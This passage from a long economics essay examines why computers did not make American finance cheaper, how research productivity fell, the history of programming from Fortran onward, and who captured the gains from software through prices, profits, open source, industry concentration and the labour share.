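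The stable percentage is surprising because a $400,000 loan needs little more paperwork than a $200,000 one. As people grew richer, the cost per dollar should have fallen gradually even without better technology. Philippon's model doesn't account for this because it assumes that twice the assets need twice the work.

### Why computers did not make finance cheaper

Customers may have got better services, or ones that are harder to provide, for the same money. It costs more to lend to poor households than to rich ones, and more to raise money for a start-up than for a large, safe company. Between 1989 and 2007 the share of the poorest 40% of American households with some debt rose from 53% to 61%. Philippon adjusted his series for such changes by counting services to harder clients as more output. The adjusted cost is lower, but it shows no significant fall over time either. The adjustment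 leaves out convenience, such as getting cash at midnight or paying a bill by phone, so the true price has probably fallen somewhat.

Another is that financial firms used the gain to outdo each other. In an early draft of *Has the U.S. Finance Industry Become Less Efficient?*, Philippon (2011) suggested that extra trading of doubtful social value had cancelled out the improvements from information technology. When a trader buys a share moments before good news, the profit comes largely from whoever sold it, so faster computers mainly help one trader beat another.

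Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim measured such a contest in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). They studied two nearly identical investments that follow the S&P 500 share index, one traded in Chicago and one in New York. When their prices briefly differ, a fast trader can profit by buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one. The typical gap lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and 7 in 2011, yet the profit from each gap hardly changed. One company spent about $300 million on a cable that cut the round trip between the two cities from 16 thousandths of a second to 13. Productivity in moving messages rose, and the public got prices that lined up a fraction of a second sooner.

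Trading at that speed is a small part of finance, however, and can't account for a steady 2% since the 1880s. Philippon also lists barriers to entry, inefficient regulation and the advantages of size, all of which would let firms keep their cost savings as rent. The history of pay is fairly consistent with this. Average pay in finance, compared with the rest of the private sector, was high in the 1920s, fell after the Depression, stayed flat from 1945 to 1980 and then rose. As with accounting clerks, part of the rise came from a change in who was employed, since cash machines removed low-paid jobs and banks hired more highly educated people. But Philippon also cites an estimate that finance professionals account for a quarter of the rise in the top 1%'s share of income between 1979 and 2005.

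Comparisons between countries are the best evidence for weak competition. *Deregulation and Financial Intermediation Cost* (Bazot, 2024) calculated unit costs for 15 countries and found that costs fell in most, especially where they had been high in the 1970s, but stagnated in the United States and Britain. Banks everywhere could buy much the same computers, so the technology can't explain the difference. Bazot suggests that the two countries had less left to deregulate and that competition there weakened. In an earlier working paper, *Financial intermediation cost, rents, and productivity*, he found that the industry kept most of its productivity gains in Canada, Britain and the United States but that elsewhere it passed them on to customers.

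Bazot's explanation is tentative, and part of the fall abroad may be catching up, because those countries began with higher costs. Still, the same machines had different results in different markets, as one would expect if pass-through depends on competition.

### Later evidence, and where fees did fall

Philippon (2019), in *On Fintech and Financial Inclusion*, announced that the American unit cost had at last declined over the previous ten years. The paper's evidence is weaker than that claim, because its charts stop at 2015 and look much like the earlier ones, and Philippon still writes that the adjusted series shows no significant decrease. A later version, *On fintech and financial inclusion*, credits more competition only "in some parts of the finance industry". In 2020 the economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz reported in *Finance and Technology* that costs were still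 stubborn even in some sectors that many new firms had entered.

Crisil Coalition Greenwich (2026), a consultancy, found that 12 large corporate and investment banks spent 41.2% more on technology in 2025 than in 2019, and that their operating costs rose by almost 25%. American consumer prices rose by about a quarter over the same period, so operating costs were roughly flat in real terms. The figures don't measure how much more business the banks did.

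Ordinary investors have done better. *Trends in the Expenses and Fees of Funds, 2025* (Li, 2026), a report for the fund industry's trade association, shows that the average annual fee on money in American equity mutual funds fell from 1.04% in 1996 to 0.40% in 2025. On savings of $100,000, that cuts the annual fee from $1,040 to $400.

Most of this fall in fees came from savers moving to cheaper funds. The average fee fell only from 1.57% to about 1.1% if every fund counts equally, regardless of size. Some of the saving is also not real, because many people now pay their financial adviser directly instead of through the fund. Funds that charge nothing for sales or advice took 46% of new money in 2000 and 92% in 2025. Someone who pays 0.05% for an index fund and 1% to an adviser pays about as much as the average equity investor did in 1996.

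Index funds, which hold all the shares in a market index, grew from 19% of long-term fund assets in 2010 to 52% in 2025. They are cheap largely because their managers do no research into which shares will beat the others. In that sense, savers gained most by giving up on trying to beat the market, which better computers had made more expensive. Meanwhile, hedge funds and private equity kept their high fees and grew. Conversable Economist's *The US Financial Services Industry* (2025) quotes Greenwood and his co-authors' description of fees as a "barbell", with very cheap ordinary products at one end and expensive ones at the other. Pension funds supplied much of the demand for the expensive products.

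Philippon's 2019 paper also works out who would gain if software made financial advice cheaper. Suppose that people who invest on their own earn a return r, and that an adviser would earn them R. Each client costs the adviser a fixed amount φ, and the adviser adds a mark-up μ on the client's wealth. Hiring one pays only for people whose wealth is above

φ ÷ (R − r − μ).

If r is 3%, R is 5%, μ is 1% and φ is $1,000, only people with more than $100,000 hire an adviser. Suppose software then becomes available that costs $50 per client and earns 4.5%. It is worth using for anyone with more than $10,000, and a human adviser is the better choice only above $190,000. People with $10,000 to $100,000 get advice for the first time, and those with $100,000 to $190,000 switch to the software. Human advisers lose the less wealthy half of their market, but many more people get advice.

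Philippon notes that this needn't reduce inequality between all groups. The result also depends on the mark-up, which stays at 1% in the example. If a few companies owned all the software and raised the mark-up to 1.45%, only people with $100,000 or more would use it, just as before.

Computers made individual financial operations much faster, but American customers paid about the same for each dollar of finance. Rivalry and weak competition seem the best explanations, although nobody has measured how much of the gain each absorbed. The industry's growth did not clearly help anyone else either. Philippon notes that more credit is associated with faster growth in poor countries but not in rich ones, where much of the extra lending since 1980 went to households buying property.

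### Eighteen times as many researchers

Chip researchers got better tools but worked just as hard as before, because the problems got harder too. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at regular intervals, and from the early 1970s the industry doubled it about every two years. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up this pace took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

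They define research productivity as the percentage growth that each researcher achieves:

research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers.

The growth rate of transistors per chip stayed about the same while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by nearly 7% a year, to an eighteenth of its old level.

Bloom and his colleagues calculated the number of "effective" researchers by dividing spending on research and development by the pay of highly skilled workers. A company that spends $10 million when such workers earn $100,000 has 100 effective researchers, even if it employs 60 people and spends the rest on equipment. More expensive laboratories would therefore increase the measured number of researchers. This matters in chip making, where equipment is expensive, although the price of a microscope also covers the labour of the people who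 made it.

Farming followed the same pattern as chips. Yields of the main American crops rose at a fairly steady percentage rate while spending on the research behind them grew several times over. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and his colleagues measured new ideas by total factor productivity growth and found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. At that rate, research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often just to keep growing at the same pace.

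Their explanation is that ideas get harder to find, perhaps because people find the easy ones first. Another economist, Benjamin Jones, gave a more specific account in 2009, which he called the burden of knowledge. Each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. If a scientist who retires at 65 reaches the frontier of her field at 30 instead of 25, she has 35 years to work there instead of 40, an eighth fewer, even though she is just as able. Researchers can specialise more narrowly instead, but then they need larger teams to solve problems that cross specialities. Jones found that American inventors were getting their first patent later in life, and were becoming more specialised and more likely to work in teams. Autor and Thompson use the same idea to counter the fear that people will run out of expertise to acquire.

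Software that helps people learn faster would do much more for research if the burden of knowledge is what slows it down than if the remaining discoveries simply take more experiments. The figures on research productivity fit both accounts.

### How to count an idea

Critics object that the result depends on treating an idea as a percentage improvement. Doubling the transistor count of the Intel 4004, released in 1971, meant adding 2,300 transistors, while doubling that of a 2014 chip meant adding billions. The table compares the two ways of counting, with each figure as a multiple of its 1971 level, and assumes that the transistor count doubled every two years for 43 years.

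| Measure of progress | Progress per year | Effective researchers | Progress per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage growth in transistors per chip | 1 | 18 | 0.06 |
| Transistors added to a chip | 3 million | 18 | 165,000 |

Researchers became 18 times less productive if their output is measured as percentage growth in transistors, or 165,000 times more productive if it is measured as the number of transistors added. Both calculations are correct, but neither measures how much the extra transistors are worth to people. The percentage is the better guide if each doubling brings roughly the same benefit. The absolute number would be better if every transistor were worth as much as the last, but hardly anyone would say that a new phone is a million times as useful as a 1971 calculator.

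Philippon raised a similar objection for whole economies in *Additive Growth* (2022). He argued that total factor productivity rises by roughly equal amounts each year, not by equal percentages, so economists should expect its percentage growth to slow. But if the yearly additions stayed the same while research effort rose 23-fold, each researcher still added only 1/23 as much. Measuring growth in amounts instead of percentages reverses the result for chips, but for the economy as a whole it only reduces the fall in research productivity from a factor of 41 to one of about 23.

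Another weakness of Bloom and his colleagues' measure is that it can't isolate the effect of computers on research. Engineers in 2014 designed chips with software that nobody had in 1971, and they could not have laid out billions of transistors by hand. Without those tools, research productivity would presumably have fallen even faster. The gain from better tools went into harder problems rather than spare time.

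Chip makers also competed and duplicated some of each other's work, and some research in any industry serves mainly to protect a company's existing products. But unlike a contest to trade a few milliseconds sooner, competition in chips gave customers much better and cheaper computers, whoever won. Researchers kept their jobs too, because companies and governments were willing to pay for many more of them.

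Spending on innovation seems to have brought the public a large return. Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers estimated in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020) that, even on very conservative assumptions, each dollar spent on innovation in the United States brings at least four dollars of benefit. That is an average over all such spending, so it doesn't show whether the last few researchers that chip makers hired were worth their cost.

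## Programming before AI

A faster chip is useful only with programs to run on it, and in the early 1950s writing a program took a lot of skilled work. A computer carries out simple instructions, such as fetching a number from memory or adding two numbers, and programmers wrote these out one by one. John Backus (1981), in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, recalls that a computer centre usually spent at least as much on its programmers as on the computer. Debugging, or finding and fixing errors, took up a quarter to a half of the machine's time.

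These costs were one of Backus's main reasons for proposing a remedy to his manager at IBM in late 1953. Expensive labour prompted an invention here, much as Habakkuk would have expected.

### Fortran

Fortran, which IBM released in 1957 for its 704 computer, let programmers write in something close to ordinary mathematical notation. A compiler, itself a program, translated each statement into instructions for the machine. Given the statement D = A + B * C, a compiler determines that the multiplication comes first and produces instructions to load B, multiply it by C, add A and store the result as D. It also assigns each number a place in memory and determines how to repeat a calculation efficiently over a long list.

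Most programmers doubted that this could work well, because similar earlier systems had slowed the computer down by a factor of five or ten. Backus's team therefore put most of its effort into producing fast instructions, and programs written in Fortran ran about as fast as handwritten machine code.

The team that built FORTRAN hoped to cut coding and debugging to less than a fifth of the work they had been. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) describes one job in which a programmer took a one-day course and then wrote 47 statements in four hours. The compiler turned them into about 1,000 instructions, or about 21 per statement. The programmer thought it might have taken three days to write the instructions by hand. The team chose this example itself and warned that a single case is seldom a good measure.

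A year later, *Automatic Programming* (Backus, 1958) reported an average of only seven instructions per statement, excluding ready-made routines. The best cost figures came from a contract programming company that kept careful records. With Fortran, each working instruction cost the company about a quarter as much as before.

A saving of that size needed a lot of new work to absorb it. Programming and debugging had made up about two thirds of the cost of solving a typical scientific problem. Suppose a problem cost $900, of which $600 went on programming and debugging. Fortran would cut the $600 to $150, halving the total to $450. Each problem would then need a quarter of the programming, so a computer centre would have to solve four times as many to keep its programmers busy. If the lower price were the only reason for growth, demand would need a price elasticity of 2.

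### "Automatic programming"

People at the time called such tools "automatic programming", and many expected them to make programmers unnecessary. IBM's *Preliminary Report* (1954) on Fortran promised that it "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging". Backus later called the team "hopelessly optimistic" about debugging. According to Ensmenger and Aspray's *Software as Labor Process*, General Electric advertised the G-WIZ compiler as a way for managers to write their own programs, and other firms made similar claims for Fortran and for COBOL, a business language. In the 1960s the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon thought it "far more likely that the programming occupation will become extinct" than that it would become all-powerful, as the AI researcher Andrew Ng recalls in a passage quoted by Willison.

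In the 1950s and 1960s, employers could not find enough programmers. Speakers at a 1954 conference estimated that 2,000 to 4,000 computing jobs were available. By 1967 the United States had 100,000 programmers, and a widely quoted industry study found an immediate need for at least 50,000 more. Some New York firms sent programming work to inmates of Sing Sing prison.

Compilers caused only part of this growth. Computers were becoming much cheaper, so businesses bought more of them and used them for larger tasks, and every machine needed programs. Compilers probably also helped people attempt work that had been too laborious. Backus mentions a program for proving theorems in geometry that he expected to need about 16,000 machine instructions. Some people writing such programs felt the job would have been virtually impossible if they had also had to deal with the details of the machine.

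Translation into machine instructions was also only part of the job. Willis Ware, a computer scientist quoted by Ensmenger and Aspray, pointed out in 1965 that no improvement in programming languages would shorten the thinking and analysis a program requires. Once compilers had sped up translation, that thinking limited how quickly programs could be written.

The forecasts were partly right about who would write programs. Backus's team wanted scientists and engineers to be able to write their own, and many did. A physicist who spends half the week writing Fortran appears in the statistics as a physicist, so counts of programmers miss some of the people who program.

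### Buying, copying and renting

Later tools mostly let programmers avoid writing software that already existed. Packaged software removed the duplication between companies. If a thousand firms each spend ten programmer-months writing a payroll program, they spend 10,000 programmer-months between them. A vendor could spend 500 on a better program and sell it to them all, because copying software costs almost nothing. The firms' own programmers would still have to adapt the package and connect it to other systems.

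Open-source software, which anyone may copy and change for free, did the same for the parts programmers use to build larger programs. Someone making an online shop no longer had to write a database or the software that delivers web pages. Cloud computing let companies rent computers over the internet instead of buying, installing and repairing their own. System administrators, rather than programmers, had done much of that work.

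Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, lists many tools that made developers more productive, including cloud computing, open source, automated testing and better ways of organising code. He doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

### Programmers and developers

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics distinguishes two main occupations in programming: computer programmers and software developers, whom it used to call software engineers. Programmers write code from other people's specifications. Developers analyse what users need and design the software, according to *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*.

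The number of programmers in the Bureau's household survey rose from more than 300,000 in 1980 to over 700,000 at its peak in the early 2000s, then fell to about half that by 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The next table shows both occupations in the Bureau's employer survey, using *2001 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software developers was the largest computer and mathematical occupation in May 2022* (2023).

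| Occupation | Jobs, 2001 | Jobs, 2022 | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 502,000 | 133,000 | −6.1% |
| Software developers | 623,000 | 1,535,000 | +4.4% |
| Both together | 1,125,000 | 1,668,000 | +1.9% |

Programmers fell from 45% of the combined total to 8%. As with bookkeepers and accountants, the occupation that carried out instructions shrank while the one that decided what to do grew. But a programmer can become a developer more easily than a bookkeeper can become an accountant, and sometimes only the programmer's job title changes.

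The historian Nathan Ensmenger suspects in The Computer Boys' *How many programmers are there?* that the Bureau of Labor Statistics moved some programmers into other categories when it revised its list of occupations in 2000. The number of full-time programmers in the household survey did drop abruptly around then, from 689,000 in 2000 to 492,000 in 2003, and was still 485,000 in 2007, according to the Bureau's *Employed full time*. Better tools are unlikely to have caused a drop of almost 30% in three years and then hardly any in the next four. Many programmers also lost their jobs in the dot-com crash.

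A single revision can't explain the whole decline. In the employer survey, the number of programmers fell from 432,000 in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2003* to 248,000 in 2017, then nearly halved again by 2022. Employers may have kept renaming jobs, and they sent some work abroad, which is easier when a specification already sets out what the code must do.

Programmers earned on average 14% less than developers in 2001 and 23% less in 2022, which suggests that the two occupations really did diverge. Renaming could also have produced some of that gap, if employers gave the new title to their best-paid programmers first.

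The combined figure is the most reliable, because reclassifying someone from one row to the other doesn't change it. It leaves out web developers, whom the Bureau counted separately by 2022, although programmers had once done much of their work. Including them raises the growth in jobs since 2001 from 48% to 56%. Either way, these jobs grew much faster than total American employment, which grew by less than 1% a year.

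### Bessen's series

To find out how far productivity rose, Bessen needed a measure of how much software the country produces. Counting programs or lines of code would not work, since a short program can be worth more than a long one. He started with the money value of software output and adjusted it for changes in price:

real output = value of software produced ÷ price index

productivity = real output ÷ number of software developers

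Suppose spending on software rises from $100 billion to $110 billion in a year while the price index falls from 100 to 95. Real output is then 110 ÷ 0.95, or about $116 billion at the old prices, so it grew by about 16% while spending grew by 10%.

Bessen found that productivity grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022, which is enough to double it in 19 years. He puts the growth of real output at about 9.3% a year. The number of developers must therefore have grown by

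1.093 ÷ 1.039 = 1.052,

or about 5.2% a year, and been about 2.6 times as high at the end as at the start.

Bessen doesn't state which years the 9.3% covers. If it runs to 2025, as some of his other figures do, productivity grew by about 4.2% a year and the number of developers by 4.9%. Either way, the number of developers grew by about 5% a year, which fits his figure of about 2.1 million developers in 2022. Growth of 5.2% a year implies about 800,000 in 2003, which is plausible beside the employer survey's 623,000 in 2001, which excludes the self-employed.

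Bessen concludes from this that demand for software was elastic enough to create jobs even as each developer produced more, as demand for cotton cloth had been in the nineteenth century.

But the agreement between output, productivity and jobs is not evidence that elastic demand caused the growth in jobs, because the three figures agree by definition, even if the price index is badly wrong. If software prices had really fallen two percentage points a year more slowly than in Bessen's index, output would have grown by 7.1% a year and productivity by 1.8%, and the number of developers would still have grown by 5.2%.

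Prices alone may not explain the growth either. If they fell by 4% a year, output would grow by 9.3% a year only if the elasticity of demand were about 2.2, close to what Bessen estimated for American cloth in 1810. With an elasticity of one, lower prices would have raised output by about 4% a year, roughly as fast as productivity grew, and the number of developers would have stayed about level. People also bought more software because they had smartphones, faster internet connections and higher incomes. Bessen's figures can't separate these causes from the fall in price.

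### Testing the productivity figure

Bessen divides output by the number of software developers alone, but in 2003 hundreds of thousands of computer programmers were still producing software too. If the number of people making software grew by 1.9% a year, as the two occupations together did in the employer survey, the same growth in output would mean productivity rose by about 7.3% a year, almost twice Bessen's rate. Demand still grew faster than productivity, which supports his main point, but by about two percentage points a year instead of five.

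The price index is harder to check, because a new version of a program may cost $100 like the old one and do more. If it is 10% more useful, the index should show a price fall of about 9%, but somebody has to judge how much more useful it is. Companies also write a great deal of software for their own use, which has no sale price to track.

Estimates therefore vary widely. The official American index shows software prices falling by about 1.8% a year between 2007 and 2022, while other estimates, mostly for earlier years, show them falling two to three times as fast. Bessen cites research with price declines similar to his own. Each extra percentage point in the annual price fall adds about a point to both output and productivity growth, so the 3.9% figure could easily be off by a point or two.

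Official figures for software publishers look very different. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Output per Worker for Information* shows that their output per worker rose 26-fold between 1987 and 2017, or 11.5% a year. This probably reflects sales more than how quickly people write software, since a publisher that sells twice as many copies of a program doubles its output without writing any more code. The Bureau's *Labor Productivity for Information* also shows that output per hour at these firms grew by 16.3% in 2004 but only 1.7% in 2007. Changes in sales are a more likely cause of that difference than changes in programmers' speed.

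### Wirth's law

Some of the gain may have gone into software that was larger and slower without being much more useful. The computer scientist Niklaus Wirth complained in *A Plea for Lean Software* (1995) that program editors needed a hundred times as much memory as an editor from 25 years earlier, although both mainly inserted, deleted and moved text. Intel's processors had become 335 times as powerful between 1978 and 1993, but Wirth thought most software had not become faster. He quoted a saying he credited to Reiser, "Software is getting slower more rapidly than hardware becomes faster", which people now call Wirth's law.

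Wirth blamed vendors for adding almost every feature customers asked for, so every customer paid for all of them but used few. He also blamed the rush to be first on the market, which left no time to simplify a design. To show there was another way, he and a colleague, Jürg Gutknecht, wrote an entire system called Oberon in three years. Its core took up less than 200 kilobytes, including an editor and a compiler.

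The case is less clear than Wirth suggests. Oberon's basic system displayed only text, without the pictures and icons that many people like. Wirth also introduced the law as a joke that nobody could prove or refute.

Slower software can also make economic sense, because programmers' time is expensive and computing is cheap. A team that builds a program from large ready-made components may finish much sooner, even if the program wastes most of the machine's power. But users may lose more time than the team saves. Suppose the team saves 100 hours but users wait an extra second each time they open a file. If a thousand office workers each open 20 files a day, 250 days a year, together they lose about 1,400 hours a year.

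An index that adjusted fully for quality would treat the extra second as a price increase. If the index ignores it, the team's 100 hours count as a gain in programming productivity, while the lost 1,400 hours slightly reduce the measured productivity of the offices that bought the program. Nobody has worked out how large such losses are across the economy, so they are a reason to treat Bessen's 3.9% as a measure of what developers produced, not of how much their customers benefited.

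## Who received the gains from software

No single calculation divides the gains from software among customers, developers and owners, so the evidence comes from studies that measure different things. Part of the gain also goes back into writing more software.

### Cheaper software

Price indexes come closest to measuring what customers gained. If a firm spends $10,000 a year on software and prices fall by 5%, it can buy the same software for $500 less. According to a note from the Federal Reserve (2026), the price of computer software and accessories for American consumers has fallen by about 5% a year on average since the late 1990s. At that rate, a program that cost $100 in 1998 would have cost about $25 in 2025.

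Other indexes show software prices falling at very different rates. Copeland (2008), in *Seasonality and Prepackaged Software Price Indexes*, used shops' scanner records to show that the price of packaged software of constant quality fell by 16.8% a year between 1997 and 2003, or by two thirds in six years. Businesses seem to have gained less in recent years. In FRED's *Price Index for Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*, an official series in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database, the price of packaged software fell by only 9% between 2017 and 2024. FRED's index for custom software, which a developer writes for one client, fell by 11%. Consumer prices rose by more than a quarter over the same period, so both kinds of software still became much cheaper relative to other things.

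The figures for custom software and for software that firms write for themselves are the least reliable. American statisticians base them partly on programmers' wages, adjusted for productivity, so customers' apparent gains depend on the size of that adjustment.

Consumers have recently lost part of their gain. The Federal Reserve note reports that consumer software prices rose at an annual rate of 73% between November 2025 and March 2026, or about 20% in four months. *AI Buildout Adds to Fed's Inflation Concerns* (Hoenig, 2026), a commentary for the broker Charles Schwab, reports that by June 2026 they were 17% higher than a year earlier, the largest rise on record. Hoenig thinks the AI building boom is raising prices for a range of technology products. Some of the increase may pay for better software, and the Federal Reserve note warns that the category is hard to measure. If a vendor adds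 an AI assistant to a subscription and charges 20% more, customers who want the assistant may have lost nothing, but the others pay more without benefiting.

### What innovators keep

In 2004 the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 2% of the value of their innovations. He studied American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001, estimating how much of the gain they kept as profit and how much reached customers through lower prices. *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that he based the 2% figure on two estimates. Innovators capture about 7% of the benefit in the first year, and their profit then shrinks by about 20% a year as patents expire and rivals catch up.

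A hypothetical innovation is worth $100 a year to society indefinitely. The innovator makes $7 from it in the first year and 20% less each year after that, which eventually adds up to $35. At a discount rate of 9% a year, the whole stream is worth about $1,211 today and the innovator's part about $26, or 2.2%.

Nordhaus counted only profit above the normal return on investment and risk, so his 2% excludes developers' wages and software companies' ordinary profits. Consumers don't receive all of the other 98%. If a bank buys better software but still charges the same fees, its owners and staff keep the gain, and Philippon's figures suggest that this happened in much of American finance.

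The estimate is also an average for the whole economy. Nordhaus thought that innovators in computing and on the internet kept even less, because ideas were easy to copy and imitators followed quickly. He suggested that investors in the dot-com boom had overlooked this. New-economy companies gained about $6 trillion in value between 1995 and 2000, which would have made sense if innovators kept 90% of the value they created. He estimated that only about $400 billion of that gain was justified.

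The largest software companies have since earned profits that make his guess seem less likely to be right. In the year to June 2025, Microsoft made a net profit of about $102 billion on revenue of about $282 billion. That may still be a small fraction of what its products are worth to customers, but competition has clearly not eliminated the profit.

### Software that nobody sells

Companies also use a great deal of open-source software without paying for it, and price indexes miss that gain. Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated the software's value in *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024) by calculating what it would cost to replace. The Stack, a technology news site, reported their estimates as $4.15 billion and $8.8 trillion. The smaller figure is the cost of rewriting the most widely used open-source programs from scratch, as the Open Logistics Foundation explains,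 and the larger is what companies would have to spend if each had to build or buy its own.

The $8.8 trillion estimate is about 2,100 times the smaller one because it counts the same code again for every company that uses it. If 2,000 companies use a package that would cost $100,000 to rewrite, the package adds $100,000 to the smaller estimate and $200 million to the larger. The larger estimate is uncertain, and *The supply and demand side economic value of open source software* (2024) gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion.

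The study's best-known claim is that companies would spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist. Companies spend about $3.4 trillion a year on software, and adding $8.8 trillion gives roughly 3.5 times as much. *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”* (Whitacre, 2024), written while Whitacre worked for the software company Sentry, calls the study fundamentally flawed.

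That total is hard to believe, because 2,000 companies without a free package would rarely each write their own. Most would buy one from a vendor, as with payroll programs, and the vendor could cover the $100,000 by charging each of them $50. A vendor with no rivals could charge far more, so the amount open source saves its users depends on how competitive the market would have been without it.

Replacement cost can also understate the benefit. A start-up that could not have afforded to write its own database may exist only because a free one was available, and the benefit to that company is much larger than the cost of writing the code.

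Very little of this value went to the people who wrote the software. About 3,000 programmers created 96% of the value to users. Some have employers who pay them for the work, but The Stack reported that the maintainer of one widely used JavaScript library was broke. The biggest gains went to professional, scientific and technical firms, followed by retailers. Households therefore benefit mostly indirectly, when those firms charge less or offer more.

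### What developers earned

Developers have done well compared with other graduates. American software developers had median pay of about $133,000 in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Full-time workers whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree earned a median of about $80,000 that year. Only part of the difference is a gain from software, because some developers have higher degrees and many could have earned high salaries in finance or engineering.

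Those figures leave out shares in the company, which can be worth more than the salary. Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2019), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, point out that employees of new technology companies often accept lower pay in return for shares, and so help to finance the business. Founders and employees own 52% of the average start-up in its first or second main round of funding, and 36% of those that reach a fourth round or later.

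The American national accounts record only some of this as pay. Statisticians try to include employees' gains from one common type of share option, but leave out "incentive stock options", whose gains the tax authorities treat as capital gains. A developer with a salary of $150,000 who makes $100,000 from such options therefore appears to have earned $150,000 from work. The total left out is unknown, and the ownership figures are little help in estimating it, because founders hold a lot of the shares and many start-ups fail.

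### Firms that write their own

Companies outside the software industry now invest more than $240 billion a year in software for their own use, up from $19 billion in 1985, according to *Innovation faces huge obstacles from big tech*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of an essay by Bessen. Large firms account for most of the increase.

Bessen (2018), in *The Policy Challenge of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that software a firm builds for its own use has different effects from software anyone can buy. Any restaurant can install the same ordering system as its rivals, so the system gives no restaurant much of an advantage. Walmart's logistics software does give it an advantage, because competitors can't buy it and few could build it.

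When two supermarket chains each spend $100 supplying a basket of goods, competition pushes the price down to about $100. If both buy a program that cuts the cost to $90, the price falls to $90 and shoppers gain the whole $10. If only one has the program, it can charge $98, take customers from its rival and keep $8 of the $10.

American industries have become more concentrated, as this argument would predict. Between 1982 and 2012, the four largest firms' share of sales rose by about 15 percentage points in retail industries and 4 to 5 points in manufacturing and services. Bessen (2020), in *Industry Concentration and Information Technology*, estimates that in-house software accounts for most of the rise in concentration since 1980. Because big firms might buy more software, he used a statistical method that tries to isolate software's effect. Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang (2023), in *Information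 Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*, also link information technology to the growth of "superstar" firms.

Profits rose too. Bessen attributes most of the increase in listed companies' operating margins between 2000 and 2014 to their computer systems. Until 1999, revenue per employee grew about as fast at the 50 largest listed firms as at other firms, but after that it grew much faster at the largest firms. Higher prices could produce the same pattern, and Philippon and a co-author have suggested that growing regulation kept competitors out. Bessen replies that industries with more mergers or fewer new entrants did not become more concentrated than others. This makes weaker competition a less likely cause but doesn't rule it out.

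Bessen argues that customers gained something, as when Walmart offered more products at lower cost. But the technology stopped spreading to rival firms the way earlier technologies had, which he thinks slowed productivity growth across the economy. Workers also gained unevenly, because more productive firms pay more.

### Software in the labour share

The share of American income that goes to workers has fallen, and some economists attribute the fall to the way statisticians count software. Statisticians used to treat software as an expense, like electricity. In 1999 they began to count it as an investment, like a machine, and in 2013 they did the same for research. They also revised the figures for earlier years.

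A hypothetical firm makes goods worth $1,000, buys $200 of materials and pays $500 in wages, including $100 to programmers who write software for its own use.

| | Software as an expense | Software as an investment |
|---|---|---|
| Value of output | $1,000 | $1,100 |
| Materials | $200 | $200 |
| Value added (output less materials) | $800 | $900 |
| Wages | $500 | $500 |
| Left for the owners | $300 | $400 |
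| Labour share | 62.5% | 55.6% |

Nobody's pay has changed, and the owners have no more cash. Statisticians now count the software as something the firm produced and assign its whole value to the owners. If the firm later spends $200 on programmers and $300 on everyone else, the labour share stays at 62.5% under the old method but falls to 50% under the new one. Buying software from a vendor has a similar effect, because statisticians no longer subtract it as a cost.

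In the published 2020 version of their paper, Koh and colleagues conclude that this accounting explains the entire decline of the American labour share. By their measure, the share fell from 54.2% in 1947 to about 51% in 2017. When they treated software and research as expenses again, the downward trend disappeared. Research accounted for the decline before the 1980s and software for the decline after that.

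Counting long-lasting software as an asset is reasonable, but attributing all the income from it to the owners is harder to defend, and Koh and colleagues object to that too. Part of that income belongs to founders and employees who hold shares in return for their work.

Barkai, Nallareddy and Ogneva (2025), in *Capitalization of Intellectual Property Products Does Not Explain the Decline*, reply that the labour share has clearly fallen in recent decades however one counts software. One of their arguments is that software goes out of date quickly, so most new software replaces old software. If statisticians subtract that loss of value, as they do to calculate net value added, how they count software hardly matters. Readers can check this by dividing employees' pay by value added in Koh and colleagues' 2019 figures for American business.

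| Employees' share of value added | 1947 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross, software and research as expenses | 51.5% | 52.3% |
| Gross, software and research as investment | 51.1% | 49.8% |
| Net, software and research as expenses | 55.8% | 59.1% |
| Net, software and research as investment | 55.6% | 58.6% |

In 2017 the change of method lowers the gross share by 2.5 points but the net share by only about half a point. The net share is the better guide to who can spend the money, because owners have to use part of the gross income to replace ageing software.

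The table doesn't show when the share rose or fell, and it leaves out self-employed people's earnings. Barkai and colleagues also object that a single straight line from 1929 to 2018 mixes a long period when the share was mostly stable with recent decades when it fell. Koh and colleagues had already tested corporations alone from 1975 to 2010, and still found no downward trend after removing software and research. So the two groups disagree about recent decades, but Barkai and colleagues have the stronger case on net income. Software explains a good part of the fall in the gross share, which is the figure people usually quote.

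### Software that replaces workers

This accounting does not show whether software takes work away from people. Aum and Shin (2020), in *Why Is the Labor Share Declining?*, noted that the American labour share began to fall more steeply around 2000, when software investment was rising, but many other things changed at the same time. Aum and Shin (2024), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, studied the question using data from Korean firms, whose accounts list software separately from other equipment.

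They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace one input with another, at 1.6 between software and labour and 0.6 between equipment and labour. At these values, if the price of software halves while wages stay the same, a firm spends about 1.5 times as much on software relative to wages (2^0.6). If the price of equipment halves instead, the firm buys more equipment but spends only about three quarters as much on it relative to wages (2^−0.4). Cheaper software therefore lowers labour's share of the firm's costs, while cheaper equipment raises it.

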